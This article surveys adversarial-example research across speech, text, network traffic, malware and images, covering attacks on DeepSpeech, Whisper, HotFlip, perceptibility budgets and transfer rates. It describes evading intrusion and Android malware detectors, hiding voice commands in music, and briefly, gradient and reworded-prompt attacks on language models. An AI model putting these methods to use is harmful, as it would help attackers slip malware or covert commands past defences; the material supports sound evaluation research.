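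The two decoders can disagree even on a recording with only two frames. Suppose that in each frame the blank has probability 0.6 and the letter "a" has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks the blank twice and returns nothing, and that alignment has probability 0.36. The transcript "a" has three alignments (aa, aε and εa) with a total probability of 0.64, so a full search would return "a". An attack that controls the most likely alignment therefore does not necessarily control the most likely transcript, and −38 dB should not be quoted as the distortion needed to fool DeepSpeech in general.

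The difficulty also depended on what the attacker wanted:

| Task | Mean distortion |
|---|---|
| Make speech transcribe as nothing | below −45 dB |
| Replace one sentence with another | −31 dB |
| Make classical music transcribe as speech | −20 dB |
| Produce 50 characters per second, the maximum | −18 dB |

Silencing speech was the easiest task, which may partly explain why longer recordings seemed easier to attack. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attacker can suppress the unwanted ones and keep those that fit the target.

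Some processing between the attacker and the model, such as MP3 compression, has no usable gradient. Carlini and Wagner computed gradients as if compression left the audio unchanged. These gradients are wrong at any single step of the attack but good enough on average. The resulting examples survived compression but had about 15 dB more distortion.

The effects of a loudspeaker and a room are harder to allow for, and researchers are still working on this. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, found that measures to make the added noise less noticeable also tended to make the attack more reliable over the air but greatly increased the computation required.

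### Why one gradient step was not enough

The fast gradient sign method failed at targeted attacks on speech. When Carlini and Wagner changed the audio along the method's single-step direction, the CTC loss at first fell faster than it did on the way to a known adversarial example. It then levelled off before reaching about 10, the value below which the transcript matched the target.

The gradient approximates the loss only near the starting point. That is often enough for an untargeted attack, because any of many wrong transcripts will do. A targeted attack has to change many frames in a coordinated way, and the best direction changes as the recording changes. Carlini and Wagner attributed the single-step method's failure here to the MFCC calculation and the LSTM, and contrasted audio with images, where the method works.

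Their own image results from 2016 make that contrast less clear. They had tested single-step attacks with randomly chosen target labels and let the step be as large as necessary:

| Image collection | Number of labels | Single step | Many small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 42% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 51% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2% | 99% |

Untargeted single-step attacks on the same ImageNet model succeeded every time. Single-step attacks on images therefore work mainly when the attacker will accept any wrong label or has few labels to choose from. The number of labels may not be the only cause, because the three collections also differ in image size and model. Still, a targeted attack on speech resembles the ImageNet case far more than the digit case, and targeted single-step attacks failed on ImageNet even without audio preprocessing or a recurrent network.

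### Houdini's partial success

Six months before the DeepSpeech result, targeted attacks on speech looked much less promising. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, wanted to attack the measure by which people judge a system, such as the word error rate. That measure counts whole mistakes, so it has no gradient. They replaced it with

P( g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ ) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

where g is the model's score for an output, ŷ its current output, y the desired output in a targeted attack, ℓ the error measure and γ a random number from the standard normal distribution. The probability varies smoothly with the model's scores, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow.

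On images, the method could change more than a single label. Cisse and colleagues used it to make one model report a standing person as lying down, and to make a model that labels every pixel of a street scene produce the outline of a cartoon minion. Both models have an enormous number of possible outputs. Untargeted attacks also worked well on a speech recogniser based on DeepSpeech 2. With the smallest changes the researchers tried, the word error rate was 2.3 times as high as with attacks through the CTC loss.

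Targeted speech attacks worked poorly unless the target phrase sounded like the original, and even then the resulting transcription could differ from the target. For one recording, the researchers aimed for "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". They concluded that targeted attacks seemed "much more challenging" on speech than on the image systems.

The Houdini formula suggests one possible reason, though the paper does not test it. Its gradient contains the factor exp(−d²/2), where d is the difference between the scores of the desired and current outputs. This factor is 0.61 at d = 1 and about 0.000004 at d = 5, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero at d = 15. If the desired transcript sounds nothing like the recording, its score may start so far below the current output's that the attack has almost no gradient to follow. The CTC loss doesn't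 contain this factor.

Carlini and Wagner then made a recogniser output any transcript they chose, with success every time. The two teams attacked different recognisers, so comparing their results can't isolate what made the difference, but both recognisers were trained with the CTC loss. Speech recognition itself was evidently not the obstacle. When a ported attack fails, one failed method isn't enough to tell whether the new domain is resistant or the attack was poorly adapted.

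### Recognisers that write one token at a time

Success on DeepSpeech doesn't show that the same attack will work on other speech models. Whisper encodes the audio and then generates the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token depending on the audio and the earlier tokens. The natural targeted loss is therefore the sum of −log P(token | earlier tokens, audio) over the target transcript. An attacker can minimise this loss with a standard gradient method, but Carlini and Wagner's second stage has no direct equivalent because Whisper has no frame-by-frame alignment to hold fixed.

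The new structure also gives attackers new targets. Whisper stops when it produces a special end token, and *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) studies attacks that try to make it produce this token to suppress part of the transcript.

Other features may make an attack harder. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) notes that Whisper can use the surrounding words to override a corrupted sound, and that its encoder takes in 30 seconds of audio at once, so clean speech on either side of an altered passage remains available. The paper offers this as an explanation for why attacks made without access to Whisper's parameters failed. It leaves the question of how far a white-box attacker could get to future work.

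### Text

Rounding a pixel value to the nearest whole number changes it by at most 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. Words can't be adjusted this finely. A language model represents each word as a vector, and a small gradient step usually produces a vector that matches no word. Moving to the nearest word may undo the change or produce a much larger one.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to rank possible edits instead of following it directly. If J is the loss and the input records which character stands at each position, then replacing character a with character b changes the loss by approximately

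∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. Without the estimate, an attacker would have to run the model once for each candidate. The estimate can be wrong because swapping a character is not a small step, so HotFlip uses a beam search to find several changes that work well together. HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as series of replacements.

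The HotFlip paper tested its attack on a classifier that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into four topics. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, it made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of stories with at least 90% confidence. People's accuracy at sorting the stories fell by less than two percentage points.

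The same idea worked far less well against a classifier that reads whole words. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the correct answer, so a changed prediction would not show that the model had made a mistake. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a replacement only if the two words had similar vectors and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. With one or two replacements per review, they could create only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly.

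The dataset, model and number of edits all changed between the two experiments, so the meaning rules do not explain the whole drop from over 90% to 2%. Ebrahimi and colleagues still attribute the shortage of examples to those rules. An attack may therefore fail to carry over from characters to words, even though both are text and the gradient calculation is nearly identical.

HotFlip's attacks were untargeted, but later attacks used similar tools to produce outputs the attacker chose. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* describes a 2019 method for finding short trigger phrases that caused targeted errors in sentiment classifiers and question-answering systems.

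Gradient-based attacks on today's language models generally use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, run the model on the shortlist, and keep the token that makes the desired response most likely. Attackers without access to gradients often ask another language model to suggest rewordings, then test them with queries. Many of these attacks append new text instead of lightly editing the original. Unless something limits the added text, they may obtain a chosen output without producing an adversarial example in the sense of a slightly changed input.

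### Data with validity rules

Records of network traffic mix numbers with categories, and the fields in each record must be consistent with each other. A UDP connection, for instance, cannot have TCP flags, because TCP is a different protocol. The attacker has little control over some values, such as a packet's round-trip time.

In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) adapted an image attack that changes only a few input values, chosen by their influence on the output. They let it raise or lower values as needed and added a step that repairs the record after each change. If the attack switches a UDP connection to FTP, a file-transfer service that runs on TCP, the repair step changes the protocol to TCP and clears every field that TCP does not use. The researchers took the rules from the training data, allowing a value with a protocol if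 the two had occurred together there at least once.

The aim was to make malicious traffic look benign. Attacks on two traffic datasets succeeded more than 95% of the time, similar to the success rates on images. In one detailed run, the attacks changed about four fields per record on average.

The victim models were weak, however. In that run, the classifier labelled 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious test records (39%) as benign before any attack, so the success rate covers only the other 3,884. Some fields were also easy to exploit. In the training data, records that used a chat service called IRC were mostly benign, so switching malicious records to IRC accounted for much of the attack's success.

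The altered traffic must also still work as an attack. A flood that no longer overwhelms its target is useless, even if the classifier misses it. Testing this would require sending real traffic through a suitable network, which Sheatsley and colleagues considered impractical for such old datasets. Instead, they kept randomly chosen fields fixed, as if the attack depended on them. The success rate began to fall noticeably when only about 12 of the 41 fields could be changed, and it was slightly under 50% with five.

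That is a high rate for so little freedom, especially since the classifier had labelled all 317 records in the test correctly and with high confidence. But randomly chosen fields only roughly approximate the ones a real attack depends on.

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with the same lead researcher, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The team learned a wider set of rules, covering combinations of all the fields instead of only those tied to the protocol. They then ran projected gradient descent, a standard image attack that takes many small steps, changing all the input values together. Up to 82% of its outputs broke the rules. The team tried to repair the invalid records and counted those they could not repair as failed attacks, and the classifier regained up to 34% of its accuracy. They argued that such domains are naturally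 more robust than images.

The choice of attack helps explain why the papers disagree. The 2021 team also built an attack that changes one field at a time, like the 2020 attack. After ten steps, at most 10% of its outputs broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for projected gradient descent, and nearly all of the invalid ones could be repaired. The rules do make attacks harder, but much of the apparent robustness came from using an unmodified image attack that didn't suit the data.

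### A method built to be general

Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton (2019), in *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modeling*, tried to avoid designing a new attack for every domain. They trained a network to produce changes to inputs, instead of searching for a change to each input separately. An *encoder* compresses the input into a short list of continuous numbers, the latent variables, with some randomness added, and a *decoder* turns those numbers into a change. If an attempt fails, the attacker can draw new random numbers and try again without another search.

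They call the framework domain-agnostic, and its overall plan and training objective stay the same across domains. But four parts have to be specified for each domain: the encoder, the decoder, a function that combines the change with the input, and a measure of similarity. For images, they used convolutional networks and added the change to the pixels. For text, they used LSTMs and had to turn each altered word vector back into a real word. For graphs, such as networks of papers that cite one another, they used a graph network as the encoder and altered the information attached to each paper. Only the similarity measure stayed nearly the same, since they used Euclidean distance throughout.

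All the attacks were untargeted and white-box. On the inputs used to train it, the attack fooled an image classifier 92% of the time, compared with 100% for two standard image attacks. On film reviews, where it could change at most 15% of the words, it succeeded 71% of the time, about twice the rate of the earlier methods it was compared with.

The text result depended heavily on a component designed for text. Choosing the nearest word is an abrupt step with no useful gradient, so Bose and colleagues replaced it during training with a smooth weighted average over the vocabulary. Without that replacement, the attack succeeded on 9% of the same reviews. On reviews not used in training, it succeeded 61% of the time with the replacement and 20% without it.

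The shared framework saves work, and it produced competitive attacks in three very different domains. But it doesn't include the targeted generator that many dependent methods need, because Bose and colleagues left targeted attacks to future work. They expected that targeted attacks would need only a new loss. That is plausible for a classifier, but an attack on a speech recogniser would need a loss that handles alignments or token sequences, as well as a decoder that produces audio.

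### What changes between domains

The table lists the parts of an attack that someone porting it has to supply, using the examples above. The text and graph attacks in it were untargeted, so their losses would need to be changed to favor a chosen output.

| Domain | Loss | Gradient path | Output structure | Validity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, image classifier | How far the target label trails its strongest rival | Through the network to the pixels | One label from a fixed list | Whole-number pixel values within range |
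| Speech, DeepSpeech | CTC loss, then the image loss in each frame with a fixed alignment | Through the recurrent network and MFCC to the audio samples | One symbol per frame, merged into a transcript | Sample values within the 16-bit range |
| Speech, Whisper | Sum of −log probabilities of the target tokens | Through the decoder and encoder to the audio samples | One token at a time until an end token | Sample values within the 16-bit range |
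| Text, topic or sentiment classifier | Classification loss | Gradient ranks possible swaps, and the attacker runs the model to check them | One label from a fixed list | Real characters or words, with the meaning preserved |
| Network traffic, intrusion detector | Rise in the target label's score as the others fall | Gradient selects one field at a time, and a repair step adjusts the rest | One label from a fixed list | Consistent fields, some beyond the attacker's control, and an attack that still works |
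| Graphs, node classifier | How far the correct label leads its strongest rival | Through the graph network to the information attached to each node | One label per node | Changes only to nodes the attacker controls |

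## Choosing what counts as a small change

A perturbation budget is harder to transfer to a new domain than the attack it limits. Applying an image budget of 8/255 to a recording requires deciding what quantity 8/255 is a fraction of, and the number has no meaning for a sentence or a program.

### From 8/255 to decibels

Most image researchers use the maximum-change norm, the case p = ∞:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

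At 8/255, each colour value can move by at most 8 steps. Carlini and Wagner followed the same convention for speech and calculated their decibel figures as

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀( maxᵢ |δᵢ| / maxᵢ |xᵢ| )

A change that peaks at a tenth of the recording's peak therefore measures −20 dB.

The formula also converts an image budget if full scale replaces the recording's peak. A budget of 8/255 becomes 20 · log₁₀(8/255), or about −30 dB, which is close to the −31 dB mean of the first targeted attack on DeepSpeech. This similarity does not show that the attack stayed within the usual image budget, or that it was about as hard to notice as an altered photograph.

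The two figures have different reference levels. If a quiet recording peaks at a tenth of full scale, a change 31 dB below that peak is 51 dB below full scale, equivalent to an image budget of only about 0.7/255.

Copying the image budget into audio causes a worse problem. Samples in 16-bit audio run up to about 32,768 in either direction, so common image budgets become:

| Image budget | Relative to full scale | 16-bit audio units |
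|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | −36 dB | 514 |
| 8/255 | −30 dB | 1,028 |
| 16/255 | −24 dB | 2,056 |
| 32/255 | −18 dB | 4,112 |

*WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on defending speech recognisers, tests attacks at limits of 500, 1,000 and 4,000 units, which are close to the values in three of these rows. It describes a change of 500 units as "fairly perceptible". So a change that would count as small in a photograph can be audible in speech.

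A peak measure also ignores how long the change lasts. In one second of audio with 16,000 samples, a click that alters one sample and a hiss that alters all of them by the same amount have the same peak, but the hiss has 16,000 times the energy, a difference of 42 dB. The signal-to-noise ratio reflects this difference because it compares the average power of the recording with that of the change. A higher ratio means quieter noise relative to the recording.

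Two real attacks can be nearly equal on one measure and far apart on the other. In an example from *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019), two methods each made a classifier label the same recording of drilling as a gunshot. The signal-to-noise ratios were 27 and 28 dB, but the peaks of the perturbations were −18.4 and −29.3 dB relative to the recording, so one peak was about three and a half times as high as the other. A decibel figure is therefore not enough to compare two audio attacks unless the measure is also given.

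### What people notice

People don't perceive pixels or samples one at a time, so none of these measures is enough to show whether they will notice a change. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports scores from LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. The average score rose from 0.09 at a budget of 8/255 to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. At 8/255 the standard deviation was 0.07, nearly as large as the average, so the same budget distorted some images much more than others. *RAID* does not call even the 8/255 changes imperceptible.

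Tests with people do not settle whether a change of 8/255 is visible. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and altered images side by side and rated the difference from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for changes of up to 8 steps and exceeded 2.5 at 16 and 32. Many viewers could still have noticed a difference when the average was below 2. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) found that people almost always missed the smallest changes but noticed stronger ones, of at most 8/255, at a "semi-consistent rate".

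The choice of attack also affects how easily people notice a change. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), three attacks with the same maximum change all succeeded 99.8% of the time, but people detected the Bandits attack at a rate of 0.54, lower than the rate for the NES attack. The paper suggests that adding a structural similarity score "might be futile", because the score closely follows the size of the change and doesn't capture what people see.

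In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers rate 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the ratings, where 1 would mean that both put the clips in the same order. The best existing measure reached 0.35, or 0.44 when volunteers instead chose which of two altered clips sounded closer to the original. However, Liu and colleagues used random noise, pitch shifts, speed changes and compression to imitate adversarial examples, instead of testing real ones. A signal-to-noise ratio makes little sense for a sped-up clip, so it might do better on added noise alone.

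### Hiding noise beneath louder sounds

A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 compression uses masking to discard parts of a recording that listeners would not hear. An attacker can likewise put noise at frequencies where louder sounds mask it.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) uses hearing thresholds from MP3 compression. For each moment and frequency in a recording, the threshold marks the loudest change that a listener should be unable to hear. Each step of the attack scales the gradient by how far the change is below the threshold, which steers the changes towards places where the recording would hide them.

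The attack targeted Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit. Without the hearing thresholds, Kaldi's transcripts had a word error rate of 1.43% measured against the attacker's target, but the noise was clearly audible, exceeding the thresholds by an average of 11.62 dB. Applying the thresholds cut the excess to 7.04 dB but raised the word error rate to 64.29%. Aligning the target words better with the recording lowered these figures to 5.49 dB and 36.43%.

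Even these runs allowed the noise to exceed the thresholds by 20 dB. When the noise had to stay within the thresholds, the average word error rate on speech was above 100%, although some attacks still succeeded.

Twenty-two listeners in a soundproofed room transcribed original and altered speech almost equally well, with word error rates of 12.59% and 12.61%. This is good evidence that the original words remained intelligible, but it doesn't show that the noise was inaudible. In a second test, listeners compared several versions of each clip. They rated the attacks that used hearing thresholds above those that did not, but usually rated the original higher still.

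Qin and colleagues built masking into the loss, using a penalty that averages the following quantity over all frequencies k:

max( p_δ(k) − θₓ(k), 0 )

Here p_δ(k) is the level of the added noise and θₓ(k) is the masking threshold of the original recording, both in decibels. The penalty is zero when all the noise is below the threshold. The researchers first found a small change under an ordinary peak limit, then removed the limit and used the penalty instead. The final change could therefore have a higher peak than the first and still be harder to hear.

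The attack produced the target transcript for all 1,000 recordings. To test what people heard, the researchers recruited 80 listeners online and gave each one 20 tasks from one of three experiments. Listeners wore headphones and could replay the clips. They excluded three people who failed questions with obvious answers.

| Task | Unaltered audio | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
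| Listener hears noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Listener judges the clip identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| Listener picks the original as the more natural of two clips | 50% expected by chance | 66% | 82% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, but the experiments, with fewer than 30 people each, were too small to rule out a small effect. Listeners did better than chance when they could compare the clip with the original. "Imperceptible" is therefore a fair description when someone hears the clip on its own. It is harder to justify for an altered version of a famous speech, because listeners can find the original.

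Defenders can use masking too. *Dompteur* (2021) describes a modified recogniser that forces attackers to put their noise where people can hear it. The examples in its listening test still fooled the recogniser, so the attack success rate alone would not show that the defence had made the noise audible.

### Playing the recording aloud

A recording played to a recogniser through a loudspeaker picks up echoes and background noise. Qin and colleagues found that the masked examples, which always worked as files, never worked in simulated rooms. When they optimised the attack over many simulated rooms at once, it succeeded about 63% of the time, or about 50% with masking added. But listeners heard noise in 83% of these masked examples, compared with 6% of the unaltered clips.

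In the earlier experiment, listeners reported noise in 19% of unaltered clips. Qin and colleagues suggest that the obviously noisy examples in the second study made clean audio easier to recognise. A detection rate therefore needs a baseline from the same session. Qin and colleagues also note that physical attacks on images need over 16 times as much distortion as digital ones, a difference of 24 dB. How an attack is delivered can therefore affect the distortion budget as much as the type of input does.

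In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) confined the adversarial noise to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, which ordinary equipment reproduces. They optimised it over echoes drawn from 615 recorded room responses, with random noise added. They hid three short phrases, such as "open the door", in each of two four-second music clips. All six combinations fooled DeepSpeech ten times out of ten, both when played from a loudspeaker half a metre away and when broadcast over FM radio.

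The noise was large, with signal-to-noise ratios from 0.2 to 13.4 dB. At 0.2 dB, the noise has almost as much power as the music. Without the room responses, the attack needed noise more powerful than the music.

Twenty-five people listened to each clip three times. After the first playing, 32–56% of them reported something abnormal, depending on the clip. The researchers then told them that the clip contained a voice, but nobody wrote down the target phrase after the second playing. After the third, they chose from eight phrases, and at most two of the 25 picked the right one.

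Yakura and Sakuma call their examples "almost unnoticeable to humans", but that describes the hidden phrase much better than the noise. They report no answers for the unaltered music, so it is unclear how many people would have found something abnormal anyway. Their clips would suit an attacker who only needs bystanders not to recognise a command, but would fail Qin and colleagues' test, which requires that listeners hear no difference.

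### Changes that are not added noise

Turning a recording down by 10% produces a difference that peaks at −20 dB relative to the original. By that measure, it is a bigger change than the average attack on DeepSpeech, but a listener would hear the same recording, about 0.9 dB quieter. Similarly, shifting a picture by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer but usually a large one in any norm (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*).

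Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, attack audio classifiers with filters. The attacker multiplies each frequency band by a number h that stays constant throughout the clip, much as a different microphone or room would strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. A value of 1 leaves the band unchanged, so the budget is |h − 1| ≤ ε for every band. At ε = 0.1 each multiplier can vary between 0.9 and 1.1, and at ε = 1 the attacker may set every band to zero. This budget uses the maximum-change norm but applies it to the filter instead of the sound, so its values cannot be compared with those for added noise.

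Even small values of ε substantially reduced the accuracy of two classifiers on environmental sounds, spoken commands and musical notes. The attacker could adjust only 128 numbers for one classifier and 64 for the other. In five of the six combinations of classifier and dataset, following the gradient worked significantly better than trying random filters within the same limit.

Dettmer and colleagues say that filtered clips sound more natural than clips with added noise. They have published listening examples and call for a study with human listeners, but have not run one. The results show that the classifiers are sensitive to filtering, but a listening study is still needed to find out how much filtering people would accept.

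### Text and programs

Changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a text, which is why HotFlip's word-level attack needed extra rules. A complete rewording can also preserve the meaning. A text budget therefore needs a check that readers would still give the original answer, as well as a count of edits.

Readers may also tolerate changes that they notice. Gilmer and colleagues cite spammers who misspell the words that filters look for. The misspellings are obvious, but readers still understand the advertisement. The same edits would be much less useful to someone who wanted to alter a film review without arousing suspicion.

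Programs raise a further difficulty because a classifier may receive only a list of a program's features, such as the permissions an app requests. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the possible feature lists the *feature space* and the actual objects the *problem space*. An attack on the features can produce a list that matches no working program. This problem hardly arises for images, because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

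"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" lists four constraints that anyone designing an attack on real objects, such as programs, should state: which edits are available, which behaviour must survive, what would look plausible to a person inspecting the result, and which routine processing the attack must withstand, such as image compression or a tool that strips unused code from a program.

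Real edits also have side effects. If z is the original program, T the edits and φ the function that extracts the features, then

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where x is the original feature list, δ the change the attacker wanted and η everything else that changed along the way. In their own attack on Android malware detectors, Pierazzi and colleagues copied working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. Each piece brought along whatever it needed to run, and those additions could move the classifier's score in either direction. The attack only added code, so as not to disrupt the malicious functions, and it evaded both a leading detector and a hardened version of it. A cap on the number of changed features would have served little purpose, since neither the phone nor its owner cares how many features an app has.

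Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a successful feature-space attack that obeys the domain's rules is necessary but not sufficient for a real attack. An object is therefore safe from that kind of evasion if no such feature-space attack exists. When one does exist, an attacker still has to build a real object with the altered features. Sheatsley and colleagues, for example, altered network records but did not turn them back into working traffic.

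### Do real attackers need small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that attackers could defeat only by making an indistinguishable change to a given input, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture heavily, because the viewers are on the attacker's side. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Even where subtlety helps, whether people notice a change depends on how long they look and whether they have reason to be suspicious, which a norm doesn't measure.

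They also tested a norm-based defence, the leading one for handwritten digits at the time, against changes it was not designed to resist. They altered only the background of each image, and the defence failed completely. The changes were large by every norm, but a person would still read the same digit.

The main defence of small-norm limits is that they make testing convenient. If the limit is small enough, every altered image keeps its correct label, so researchers can score any number of images without having people check them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose such limits as a toy problem for this reason, hoping that solutions would generalise. Gilmer and colleagues answer that the best solutions to the toy problem seem not to have generalised to other kinds of attack. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both papers, still defends small-norm work as basic research that may later benefit security.

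The reply is good enough for comparing two defences on the same images. It is much weaker support for a portability claim, because someone has to show again in each new domain that changes within the limit don't change the correct answer. The laundering attack on vision-language models comes closer to needing a small change than the examples from 2018 do, because the user must take the altered picture for an ordinary one. But the user usually has no original to compare it with, so the change need not be invisible.

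### What to record

An evaluator should choose the measure, the limit, the observer and the check before running the attack, and report all four with the success rate. The entries below are examples:

| | Photograph | Speech played in a room | Malicious app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Largest change to any colour value | Signal-to-noise ratio and excess over the masking threshold | Permitted types of edit |
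| Limit | 8/255 of full scale | A value in decibels for each measure, with its reference level | Additions only |
| Observer | Viewer who has not seen the original | Bystander who does not expect a command | Analyst who inspects the app |
| Check | Viewers judge altered and unaltered images | Listeners judge altered and unaltered clips in the same room | Automated tests of the app's functions, then an expert's inspection |

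When people are asked to judge altered inputs, the record should include the exact question, whether participants had the original, how often they could replay a clip, and their answers for unaltered inputs. It should also list who took part and what else they could see or hear. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) recruited 25 colleagues and friends, and its survey's audio player displayed a small picture of each waveform, so some participants may have judged the clips partly by eye.

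## Measuring transfer between image models and image datasets

Researchers have measured how well adversarial examples transfer between image classifiers far more often than between any other models, so they usually compare speech and text results with image results. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* collects more than a hundred transfer attacks. Their success rates range from 0% to nearly 100%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers set up the test.

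### The standard test

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) ran an early version of the test that later work follows. They randomly chose 100 images that five classifiers trained on ImageNet all labelled correctly, and gave each image a target label with an unrelated meaning. They then made adversarial examples on one classifier, the surrogate, and tested them unchanged on the other four.

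They measured untargeted transfer (the share of examples that the victim model mislabels) separately from targeted transfer (the share to which it assigns the attacker's chosen label).

If the test includes images that the victim model already gets wrong, those errors count as successful attacks. An attack that did nothing would score 25% on a classifier with a 25% error rate. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, replacing a basic untargeted attack with a stronger one raised the success rate on a vision transformer from 7.5% to 31.9%. On an adversarially trained network, the same replacement raised it only from 39.7% to 41.9%. The network's ordinary errors probably account for most of both figures.

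An attack's success rate on the surrogate matters too. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested two targeted attacks that never produced the chosen label on any of three victim models. On the surrogate, one had succeeded 99.4% of the time and the other only 13.6%. The first attack failed to transfer, but the second rarely worked even on the surrogate, so it had few successful examples to transfer.

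Including the surrogate in an average can overstate how well an attack transfers. In the same 2026 review, a targeted attack called SU has an average success rate of 10.8%, but this falls to 3.4% without the surrogate, on which SU always worked.

Some victims are hard to fool even with full access, so Wang and colleagues also divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the victim. In one of their tests on adversarially trained classifiers, examples from the same surrogate fooled one victim 1.4% of the time and another 8.4%. Direct attacks succeeded 14.2% and 42.0% of the time, so the ratios are about 0.10 and 0.20, a twofold difference rather than the sixfold difference in the raw transfer rates.

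### Why chosen labels were harder to transfer

In the 2016 experiment, the other classifiers mislabelled 61–95% of the untargeted examples made using a single surrogate model. They gave the attacker's chosen label to only 0–4% of the targeted examples, although the surrogate gave that label to all of them. Random noise never produced a chosen label.

The changes were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 steps on the 255-step colour scale. Under the now common limit of 16/255, that size cannot exceed 16. Changes smaller than 2 by the same measure still fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly.

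Liu and colleagues also found evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of transfer, which relies on different models learning similar weights. On ImageNet, the gradients of different models were almost at right angles to each other.

The models did share the approximate outline of the region where they gave the correct label. Liu and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices around one image, and the five models' boundaries for this region nearly coincided. An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of that region. Further out, the models assigned different labels, so a change that produced the target label on one model usually produced some other label on another. The plots cover only one image, but they fit the gap between the untargeted and targeted success rates.

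Targeted transfer to the fifth classifier rose to 11–46% when the researchers attacked the other four at once, with somewhat larger changes to the images. They also tried the examples on Clarifai, a commercial service with its own set of labels. They judged its labels close to the target for 18% of the examples made on four classifiers, compared with 2% of those made on one. The laundering attack on vision-language models also uses several surrogate models at once.

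### Longer searches and trained generators

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes how one team in a 2017 competition tested targeted adversarial examples made in ten steps on a single surrogate model. The examples lowered the accuracy of other models, but those models almost never gave the label the attacker had chosen.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) summarises a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues, who found that researchers had overestimated the difficulty of targeted transfer because they stopped their attacks at ten steps, which was too early. Simply replacing the usual cross-entropy loss with one that maximises Z_t, the surrogate's raw score for the target label, also helped a great deal.

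The gradients may explain this. Let p_t be the probability the surrogate gives the target label, and Z_t the label's score. Under cross-entropy, the gradient that raises Z_t has size 1 − p_t, which falls to 0.01 once the surrogate is 99% sure of the target. When the attack maximises Z_t directly, the gradient stays at 1. The attack therefore keeps raising Z_t after the surrogate has been fooled, and the extra margin may help the example fool another model.

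*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports results for this loss after 20, 100 and 300 steps. For one pair of networks, targeted transfer rose from 31.4% to 64.0% and then 71.8%. For another pair, it rose only from 0.3% to 1.3%. The choice of networks mattered far more than the number of steps.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, trained a separate network for each target label instead of searching afresh for each image. The network learns to alter any picture so that the surrogate's internal features resemble those of real pictures of the target, such as fire engines. Training used 50,000 ordinary pictures and 1,300 of the target. With a limit of 16/255, the results on a victim called WideResNet, averaged over ten targets, were:

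| Attack and surrogate | Victim gives the chosen label |
|---|---|
| Standard gradient attack, VGG-19 | 0.25% |
| Trained generator, VGG-19 | 32.63% |
| Trained generator, ResNet-50 | 78.25% |
| Trained generator, four ResNets | 92.63% |

The generator accounts for the difference between the first two rows, and the surrogate for the rest. Neither helped much against strong adversarial training. The generator made with an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded 0.56% of the time on a ResNet-50 trained that way.

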